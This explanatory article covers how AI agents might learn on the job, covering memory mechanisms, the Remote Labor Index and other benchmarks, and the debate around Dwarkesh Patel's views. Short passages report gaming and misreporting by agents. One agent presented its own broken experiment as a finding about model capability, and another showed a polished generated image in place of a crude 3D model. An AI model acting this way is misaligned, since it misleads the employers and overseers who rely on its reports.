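# Reliability of AI systems as remote workers: what it would take for a model to learn from feedback like a human employee

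## Where a deployed model can keep what it is taught

An AI remote worker is an AI system that does the computer-based work of an employee, such as answering email, keeping accounts or writing code. A human employee also gets better at the job when someone points out a mistake. Critics argue that today's AI systems lack this ability because the model inside them does not change as people correct it. Researchers usually call the ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement at later tasks from the experience and feedback a system receives while in use. How far the critics are right depends partly on engineering, and first on where such a system can store a lesson.

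Suppose a small firm uses an AI system to enter its suppliers' invoices in the accounts. Some of the stock is on consignment, meaning the supplier delivers it before the firm has bought it. The firm books these goods by delivery date. The system hasn't been given this rule, so it books a batch that arrived on 28 March under the invoice date of 9 April, in the wrong quarter. The manager notices and explains the rule once, which would probably be enough for a human clerk.

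### From training to the office

The core of the system is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers set the weights by training the model, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They run examples through it, and where the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, either with further selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

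The developer then deploys the finished system, which means putting it into use. From then on, people normally run the model without training it. The model uses its weights to compute an answer from the text it receives, but the weights don't change. It processes the manager's sentence about consignment goods in the same way, so that sentence doesn't change the weights either.

A model on its own cannot open an invoice or write to a ledger. It needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, assembles what the model reads and stores whatever must carry over from one piece of work to the next. (The safety report uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing.) When the model's output names a tool, such as a search for the delivery note, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again. An agent is a language model working in this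 loop.

An agent can hold what it has learned in its context, an external memory or its weights, according to the research survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026).

### The context

The context is all the text and other data that the model can read at one time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the context in its documentation to a "working memory", distinct from the model's training data. In the invoice case, the context holds the firm's instructions, the text of the invoice, the results of each tool call and the manager's remark. Each exchange adds to the context, and the model processes all of it again at every step.

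A correction in the context works at once. If another consignment invoice comes up the same afternoon, the agent can book it properly because the manager's sentence is still in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the model improves within a session by using what is in the context, with no change to its weights. A session is one continuous stretch of work with the agent. When it ends, the context is lost, except for anything the harness has saved. The correction may be lost even sooner, because contexts have a limit, and near that limit a harness will often replace the older parts with a summary that may leave the correction out.

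A correction given in one session benefits only the people in that session. If a colleague opens a second session with the same agent, that session does not contain the correction.

One rule costs little, but the cost adds up over many. Software measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By Anthropic's count, a million tokens is now roughly 555,000 words, so a thirty-word rule takes about 54 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of one of the strongest public models, lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input, or $0.20 if the provider still has the same text ready from an earlier reading. A thousand such rules would cost about 43 cents to read afresh and about one cent to read again. That expense is tolerable, and the greater difficulty is that the model has a thousand rules in front of it while it processes one invoice.

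### External memory

The harness can keep a lesson beyond the session by using external memory, which consists of notes, rules or past cases that it stores outside the model and adds to later contexts. The model's weights don't change, so it relies on in-context learning to apply what it reads there.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is the simplest example. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every session starts with a fresh context, and that two kinds of text file carry knowledge from one session to the next. People write one kind, and the model writes the other from the corrections and preferences it picks up while working. ChatGPT does more in the background. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a separate process goes through a user's past conversations, writes a memory from them, and shows the user a summary they can correct.

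More elaborate systems keep a store that the agent searches. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe one that their company sells. When a task is over and feedback has come in, the agent uses one more turn to rewrite the episode as a short rule of the form "when this, then that". The rule goes into the store with a title and the question a future agent would probably ask when it needs the rule. For the invoice agent, the rule might be "when an invoice covers consignment goods, then book it by delivery date", and the question might be "Which date do I use for this supplier's goods?"

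Such a note lasts until someone deletes it or the software prunes it. Who benefits depends on where it is stored. Claude Code has separate files for a single user, for everyone on a project and for a whole organisation, so a rule in the manager's personal file doesn't help a colleague. The store that Tablan and colleagues describe serves every agent with access to it, across users and models. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) counts this sharing among the main attractions of external memory, along with people's ability to read and edit it.

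Notes are easy to write, but they need upkeep. Every note the harness loads takes up context, and Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less well. It also warns that the model treats these files as context and the software does not enforce them, so the model may not follow a written rule. A searchable store avoids loading every note, but a search can miss the right rule. *Continual Learning in Transition* points out that such stores get worse as they grow, because stale and low-quality entries crowd the search results, and concludes that a memory system must be able to discard entries as well as add them.

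### The weights

Further training can also store a lesson in the model's weights. The lesson then takes up no room in the context and needs no search. It lasts until later training overwrites it or the developer replaces the model, and it reaches everyone who uses those weights.

A developer may serve thousands of businesses from one set of weights, so a change made for the firm with the invoices would also reach another business that may well book consignment goods by invoice date. A separate copy for each customer, or a small set of extra weights on top of a shared model, would avoid this problem, but somebody has to train, test and run each one. Many customers don't have that option anyway. In documentation from the spring of 2026, Anthropic told customers that its programming interface, the channel through which other companies' software uses its models, did not offer fine-tuning. A firm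 that runs an openly available model on its own machines can retrain it, if it has the staff.

Tablan and colleagues list three drawbacks of changing a model's weights: it requires training infrastructure, every update needs new evaluation and safety checks, and the model may lose earlier abilities when it trains on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The list is not controversial, though Tablan and colleagues sell a product that avoids all three. *Decoupling Memory from Context* adds that a lesson stored in one model's weights is hard to move to another model. This matters for a firm that changes models every few months, because it can give the new model its notes but not the old model's training.

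Some products do change their weights from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of real interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests that the new version is no worse than the last. The whole cycle takes about five hours. This is learning after deployment, but it requires far more feedback than the manager's one sentence. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. The method therefore has low sample efficiency, which is the amount a learner improves per example or piece of feedback. Composer learns what programmers in general like, and Jackson and colleagues say they are still exploring how to fit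 it to a single organisation.

### The update as a formula

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve over a series of professional assignments, puts notes and training into one expression:

(new weights, new memory) = U(old weights, old memory, experience)

In symbols, this is (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ), where θ is the weights, s is what the harness keeps between sessions, e is the experience available to learn from, and n counts the updates. U is whatever procedure turns experience into a lasting change, such as a training algorithm, an instruction to the model to write a note after each job, or both. The context is not a separate variable because what happens in a session reaches U only as part of e. An agent can follow a correction during a session even if its U leaves the weights and memory unchanged.

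In most products the weights stay frozen and only the memory changes, so the expression becomes (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) reports that widely deployed agents keep their experience in external stores by default, and that training it into the weights remains uncommon. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives cost and complexity as the reason, and concludes that all adaptation then has to come through what the model reads. Critics who say the model does not change are therefore right about θ for most agents. Whether they are right about the agent as a whole depends on how much a growing s can help a fixed model that has to write, find and apply the notes itself.

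The experience e can contain a lot of information or very little. Tablan and colleagues distinguish two grades of feedback. An outcome verdict indicates only whether the finished work was right or wrong, as when the accountant sends the March figures back without comment. The agent can learn from it that this entry was a mistake, but has to guess whether the date, the amount or the account was wrong. A correction indicates what was wrong or what should have been done. The manager in the example supplies a correction.

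A user gives feedback on each task only once. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, consider this the main difference between learning in use and training beforehand. In training, a model can attempt the same task many times and get a score for each attempt. In an office, tasks come in the order of the work, and the user judges one result and moves on. To test for learning under these conditions, Tan and colleagues run an agent through a series of tasks and subtract the scores of an identical agent whose weights and memory stay fixed. The average difference is the gain from experience. The comparison is needed because a strong model may score well on every task without learning anything from the earlier ones.

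### Four things the manager may want

When the manager says that consignment goods go by delivery date, she may want up to four things, and an agent can do some of them without the others.

She certainly wants this invoice fixed, and the context is enough for the agent to do that. It has to find the entry, change the date, and leave the rest of the ledger alone.

She also wants the agent not to repeat the error tomorrow, so something has to outlast the session. The agent may never write the note, or it may write one that the next session does not load. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes the model keeps for itself, so the model starts work without seeing any rule further down. In Tablan and colleagues' system, nothing loads automatically, and the agent has to think to search. Even when the note is loaded, the model may overlook it.

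Next month an invoice arrives from a supplier new to the agent, and the manager wants the rule to apply to it too. A note to use the delivery date for Hartley Ceramics will not help, although it would have prevented the same error with Hartley for years. The lesson has to cover consignment goods in general, and the agent must recognise them even when the new supplier's paperwork is marked "sale or return" rather than "consignment". The agent can also apply the lesson too broadly and start booking ordinary purchases by delivery date. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* argues that durable rules that hold regardless of context belong in the weights, or in some other part of the system that training can change, and that notes suit the record of particular episodes. That may be right for a skill such as reading invoices, but it is less convincing for a house rule, which holds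 in one firm and only for as long as the firm wants it.

When a firm changes its policy, the manager wants the old rule gone. If the rule is in a note, removing it can be as easy as deleting a line, provided that there is only one copy. If another copy survives in a different file, the agent has two contradictory rules, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick between them arbitrarily. OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, whose earlier memory could keep treating a user as being in Singapore after the trip was over. The newer version revises its memories as time passes, but an accounting policy usually has no end date, so somebody has to tell the agent when it changes. If the rule is in the weights, removing it means more training, with the same risk to everything else the model can do. Sometimes the agent also needs to remember the old rule. If the change takes effect in January, an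 invoice for goods delivered in December may still arrive in February, and whoever enters it needs to know the old policy.

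## What counts as an AI remote worker, and how much remote work agents can do

Writers on AI use "remote worker" for systems that can do tasks, projects or jobs. A task is a single piece of work, such as entering an invoice. A project, such as drawing up a firm's quarterly accounts, has many steps and a result that somebody has to accept. A job, such as being the firm's bookkeeper, is ongoing, and the employer expects whoever does it to know the business better over time. An agent that handles tasks well may still be poor at projects, or may complete projects but never get better at the job.

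### The drop-in remote worker

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" goes back to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It describes an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can work alone for weeks to complete a large project. Firms usually have to rearrange their work around new software, but Aschenbrenner expected such an agent to fit into a job designed for a human, so that firms could adopt it quickly. He compared OpenAI's GPT-4 to a smart recruit five minutes after arrival, who hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. That recruit is useful a month later, and he suggested that a very long context might make a model useful in the same way.

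Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, proposed two more exact tests in a June 2025 essay and gave the year by which he thought AI had an even chance of passing each. In the first, an AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It has to collect receipts from various websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. He gave 2028 for this test. In the second, an AI video editor must, after six months, understand Patel's preferences, his channel and its audience as deeply as a human editor would. He meant this as one example of AI learning on the job as quickly as a human in any white-collar work, for which he gave 2032.

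An agent could pass the tax test and remember nothing from it the next day. The editor test requires improvement over the six months, so a system that starts out excellent and stays the same would fail. Patel predicted that AI would pass the editor test four years after the tax test because he saw no obvious way to build such learning into current models.

Others have disputed both of Patel's dates. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers whom Patel had interviewed, expected an AI to handle the taxes by the end of 2026. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to the essay that he roughly shared Patel's date for the taxes. But he saw a 50% chance of the editor's kind of learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to be speeding up AI research by then. The widest disagreement is therefore about the job, which is also the hardest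 of these to test. A project is easier to test because it ends with something a judge can look at.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The best-known test of whole projects is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that a standard test could not handle. They excluded local photography because it needs somebody on the spot, search-engine optimisation because a judge would have to wait for the results, and back-end programming because it is hard to inspect in a web browser.

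That left 43 categories. The researchers posted a job in each one and asked the freelancers they hired for work they had already done. The 358 freelancers, who averaged 2,341 hours and 89 jobs on Upwork, sold them 550 past projects for $15 to $200 each. The researchers checked the projects in several rounds and removed many, including any that required talking to the client. The final set has 240 projects in 23 Upwork categories. Of these, 207 came through the job posts. Most of the others came from professionals who gave permission to use work the researchers had found online.

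Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable, which is the professional's finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* includes a brief in which a client asks for a new version of their engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold, and supplies a photograph and a table of specifications.

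The professionals also reported how long each project took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects, the most expensive of which cost more than $10,000, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633, or roughly $22 an hour. This is skilled work, but much of it is cheap by the standards of a law firm or a bank.

An agent gets the brief, the files and a list of file formats that the judges can open, and works alone until it delivers. Three people then independently compare its deliverable with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Each grades it as worse than the professional's, as good, or better, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist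 for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of a professional standard.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the agents' work in the first round was unacceptable, and it is easy to agree on failures as obvious as an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, which is enough to spot a cartoonish drawing but may not be enough to find a bad joint in a mechanical model.

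The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally, so the researchers also calculate how much cheaper agents make the whole set of projects. They call this "autoflation":

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

Here H is the professional's price for a project, A is the cost of the cheapest agent that did it acceptably, and Σ means the sum over all projects. If no agent succeeded, A is infinite and the client pays the human price. An agent that does a $200 project for $30 therefore takes $170 off a total bill of $143,991. A simpler measure adds up the prices of the projects an agent completed. The best agent in the first round completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were cheaper than average and together were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total.

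### Why agents failed

Most of the early failures were the kind a client would notice at once. Mazeika and colleagues categorized the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. They found that 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that did not match each other. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. One agent turned in an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

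According to Mazeika and colleagues, many of the failures happened because the agents could not check their own work and fix mistakes. This was worst on tasks where checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. Agents did better when the work was mainly text or a single image or sound file. They wrote good reports, made logos, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and wrote code for interactive charts.

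### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 Manus had the highest automation rate of the six agents, at 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two projects. By February 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 4.2%.

Rates jumped again in July. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure was provisional because, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains, the US government had restricted access to the model when only 218 of the projects were ready to judge. Even if it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety and the July leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now give 15.8% for Fable 5.

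Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has since reached an automation rate of 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, according to Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The best rate has therefore risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year, doubling about every three months. That pace can't last long, because two more doublings would take the rate past 100%. Hinchcliffe warns against reading the rate as the share of the world's jobs that AI can now do.

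Longer software tasks tend to be harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer, and if anything slightly more successful. Current agents finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly. So an employer can't tell whether an agent will manage a project from how long it would take a person.

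### How much of the rise came from the harness

The models improved over this period, but so did the harness. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents in the earliest setup had one hour per project and a computer with little of the relevant software. By July 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip where the project needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The agent ran in a commercial harness, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, with an added tool for clicking and typing in ordinary program windows. The spending limit per project rose from $30 in Scale's original setup to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

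The July harness also had a second agent, the critic, which opened each deliverable, took screenshots and compared it with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic found no more problems or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own output, and says it improved the results.

The Center for AI Safety does not report how much of the rise came from these changes. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even after Scale and the Center had improved the software and the time limit, so more hours and programs did not help much while the model was weak. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same harness with the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Most of that difference must come from the model, although Fable 5's larger budget may have contributed.

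Fable 5 might still have done badly in the 2025 harness, since a stronger model may also get more out of a critic and a long time limit. Settling this would require running one model in both harnesses. The closest evidence is a small comparison from 2025, in which Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two harnesses. It scored 1.7% (four projects) when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% (two projects) when it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard. These numbers are too small to say much about the effect of the harness.

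### Why other tests give other scores

In February 2026, the best agent completed 4% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, while agents scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval, two other tests of professional work. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI models, and GDPval comes from OpenAI. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes such differences to the content and context of the tasks. Brand and Burnham, who write for the research group Epoch AI, compared the three tests in detail.

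| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly design, video, audio and other media | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Source of the tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts for the test | Written by experts for the test |
| Files supplied | Only what the project needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
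| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Judge | Humans, against a professional's work | An AI, against a checklist | Humans, against a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Differences in the kind of output required probably explain most of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer's quote as a spreadsheet. Language models had much more practice with text and tables than with the 3D models and animation in the Remote Labor Index, and at the time they were weak at tasks that required seeing or hearing. The harness also limited the agents, because some of the freelance work calls for programs such as Photoshop, which don't run on the agents' Linux desktop, so they had to use free substitutes.

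Agents score lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, although its tasks are shorter. Its developers used language models to help make the tasks harder, and they placed each one in cluttered folders. For instance, an agent asked whether a data breach involved personal data under European law also finds files on another client and on privacy law outside Europe. A new employee's shared drive is more like this than like a neat folder of inputs, though Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic the clutter is.

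Results also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on four earlier systems. The AI judge ranked newer models in nearly the right order but passed far too many of their projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans had passed 8.33%. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the proper software, which AI judges, like AI workers, still do badly. The problem is smaller for APEX-Agents, where about nine in ten answers are text and the checklist consists of facts.

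A checklist score can also greatly overstate the quality of an agent's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents regular work from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for staff. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average in October 2026. Yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

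The requirements that agents missed were often the important ones. In a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about what the models could do. An employer who received that report would have to check the whole experiment, and might not save any time. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when making a graphic, but included so much information that the graphic was unreadable.

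The agents did reach the standard for basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. Epoch's staff handed over this one task and kept the rest, and none of them lost their job to a drop-in remote worker. This matches what Brand and Burnham predicted in February. They expected good scores on such tests to mean that people do less of the execution and spend more time delegating and checking.

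### A changing brief, a manager's comments and a second month

A freelancer's client often changes the brief halfway through, but agents in the Remote Labor Index start with a complete one. The researchers checked that each brief contained everything the project needs, and they excluded work that depends on dealing with the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham criticize all three tests for giving the agent one prompt and taking one set of outputs, whereas people at work go back and forth to find out what somebody wants. They also note that the tasks are separate from any company's policies and processes. An agent could do well on all three tests without ever having to ask about a policy like the rule on consignment goods.

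The agent also gets no comments from a manager, although the judges of the Remote Labor Index write a reason for each verdict, such as that the floor plan doesn't match the sketch. A human freelancer would read that and send a second version, but the agent's part in the project ends with the first delivery. In the July harness, a critic comments on the work before delivery and the agent revises it. But the critic has only the same brief to work from, so its comments can't tell the agent about preferences the brief leaves out, such as that the ring's owner finds the prongs too thick.

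The Remote Labor Index also has no clients who return with a second project. It scores each deliverable separately, so an agent that kept nothing from one project to the next could in principle reach 100%, while one that began badly but improved with every correction could score close to zero. Patel wants his video editor to be better after six months than on the first day, but an automation rate measures only first-day performance.

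## The argument that AI systems cannot learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel based his case against today's models, in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, on his own experience with them. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online and draft essays with him. These are short, self-contained text tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the results did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, such as what his audience responded to, and he had no way to help a model improve like that.

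His argument has four steps:

1. Employees are valuable mainly because they improve with practice and feedback, and less because of their raw intelligence.
2. People who use a model cannot give it feedback that lasts.
3. Better prompts, written notes and custom training do not make up for this.
4. Models will therefore not fill most white-collar jobs until they can learn on the job.

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office task to automate them all within five years. Patel agreed that many tasks would be automated. A model could already rewrite his transcripts, though imperfectly, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned his preferences.

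### What people gain from time on the job

Patel supports the claim about employees with the example of his own editors. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he also cites the common remark that a new hire takes six months or more to become worth the cost. The economists Kathryn Shaw and Edward Lazear measured the effect in *Tenure and Output* (2008) at a company that replaces car windscreens, where output is easy to count. They found that a fitter's output rises very steeply over the first eight months.

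For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced and skilled workers got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

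So months on the job are worth a lot, as Patel says. But the assistant was a language model trained on past support chats, with attention to what the best workers did, and its suggested sentences gave new workers the equivalent of roughly four months of experience. Evidently, much of what each worker had been learning separately was the same for everybody, and a company can pass on that shared knowledge without a model that learns on the job. Patel's argument therefore has to rest on knowledge that is specific to one employer or changes from week to week.

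Feedback also helps people less than the argument implies. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 measured effects. On average, feedback raised performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate gain, but it lowered performance in more than a third of cases. It worked less well the more it drew attention away from the task and toward the person. Patel compares his tools with editors who have done very well working for him. A fair comparison would also include employees who need to hear the same correction three times, or who take it badly and get worse.

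Employees also learn from what they read, observe and do, not only from what others tell them. The software engineer ezyang, in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026), describes what an experienced engineer does on joining a big company to lead a multi-year project. They start by reading the code and documents, talking to people, sitting with the colleagues on call for breakdowns and taking on small starter tasks, rather than by coding. Some of this learning has to take time, because an engineer can't learn from releasing a feature until they have released it.

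### Notes and the saxophone

The most outdated part of the argument is the claim that users cannot give a model lasting feedback. In June 2025 Patel described writing essays with a model, passage by passage. Its first few suggestions would be bad, but after he rewrote a whole paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions could be good. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned about his style. Today Claude Code or ChatGPT might well save a note of it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) compares a model with such notes to Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Leonard can act on what he once found out, but he has to reread it each time.

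Patel thinks that written notes can't pass on a skill, and he uses learning the saxophone as an analogy. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no student would succeed, however good the notes became. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagined an infinite line of students who wrote the notes themselves, and he still thought they would fail. He wrote that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

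Playing the saxophone is a skill of the lips, fingers and ear, and nobody can put much of it into words. But a model that reads a firm's notes already knows how to read an invoice, just as a professional saxophonist who joins a new band already knows how to play. A pencil mark on the sheet music is enough to tell her that this band skips the second repeat, and the rule about consignment goods can be written down just as easily. An editor's sense of Patel's taste is somewhere between that rule and the skill of playing, and the saxophone example doesn't show how much of it would fit in a note.

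His own evidence from computer work is weaker. When the harness replaced a long Claude Code session with a summary, the model would often undo an improvement they had worked hard to find together, because the summary left out why they had made it. The fault lay in the summary, which could have included the reason. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that newer models also use their notes more successfully. It reports that Kimi K2.5 always brought up an irrelevant note about apples at the start of its context, while Claude ignored it. It predicts that notes and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 if such improvements continue.

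The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was blunter and called the trouble with the essays a "Skill Issue". He argued that Patel had put a lot of work into his tools, but far less than someone could. He granted that doing more would not yet be a good use of Patel's time. This concession largely supports Patel's argument, because a human editor can learn his style without Patel having to build anything. If a model needs an engineer to set it up for each employer, the savings on wages must also cover the engineer's pay.

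### Custom training and the macrophage

An employer could also have somebody train the model for the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that classifying images is a textbook problem and they could easily train a model to do it.

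Patel thought this reply showed why he and the optimists disagree. Each lab prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build a training process for this lab's macrophages and another for each of its other small tasks, of which there are perhaps a hundred in a working day. A person learns each task from an explanation and some practice. In Patel's view, human labour is valuable because employers don't have to build these training processes.

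He also cited the AI companies' own spending as evidence against them. They pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, since people don't rehearse every program they might one day need, and that if they weren't, AI that could do any job was not close. But advance practice could still be useful for models that learn on the job. Medical schools teach anatomy in advance and leave doctors to learn a particular ward's habits when they work there, and an AI company could sensibly do the same.

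Teaching a skill once is also cheaper than having every office teach it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but others would go much further and specialise models in layers. A company could train a general model for legal work, then for the law of one country, then for a large firm and perhaps for each of its departments. Notes and a long context would only have to supply what the training had not covered. The result might not match a good human's work, but many clients would accept an adequate podcast edit, for example, at a much lower price.

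The call-centre study supports this approach for work that thousands of people do in much the same way. It is weaker support for the biologist's case, since only a couple of people in the lab may look at its slides. Having few users also makes a model more expensive to run. Chips run a model efficiently only when they serve many requests from the same weights at once, more than 2,400 by Patel's rough calculation for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model. He estimated in August 2026 that one person with private weights might use over a hundred times as much computing for the same work. Unlike a podcaster, a bank could send its own copy enough requests to run it efficiently. The extra computing is needed only if the lessons change all the weights, since a small set of extra weights on a shared model would be cheaper.

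Some work is also hard to rehearse. In a June 2026 essay, Patel asks why AI had improved much faster at programming than at using ordinary websites, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item. He argues that reinforcement learning needs many attempts at exactly the same task. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software with a feature missing, but if it sends a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can get round this by building imitation websites, and Patel expects AI to help build them. But nobody can build a good enough imitation of a court case or an election campaign for a model to practise on. Real ones take months and each happens only once, so a model has to learn a lot from very few of them.

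Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more optimistic about Patel's own tasks. In a comment on the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve them and that an AI could run the training itself, though nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use product.

### Six months in the context

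Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued against Patel in 2025 in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argued that a model would need neither a summary nor a training run if it could keep everything from its first six months in its context. He calls learning on the job a systems problem, because he thinks models can already adapt and people don't give them enough to adapt to. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant material from their job into a form that a model can easily read. He had never tried it with his own newsletter, although everything on it came to only 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate and would have fitted into an existing model's context.

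Lambert also objects to the goal of making models learn as people do, which he compares to trying to build a bird when the industry is already on its way to the Boeing 737. He expected products to manage a user's information better in 2026 and to seem to adapt rapidly in about 2027. He shared Patel's concern about the models of 2025, which he considered hopeless at this without such memory features, but disagreed about the remedy.

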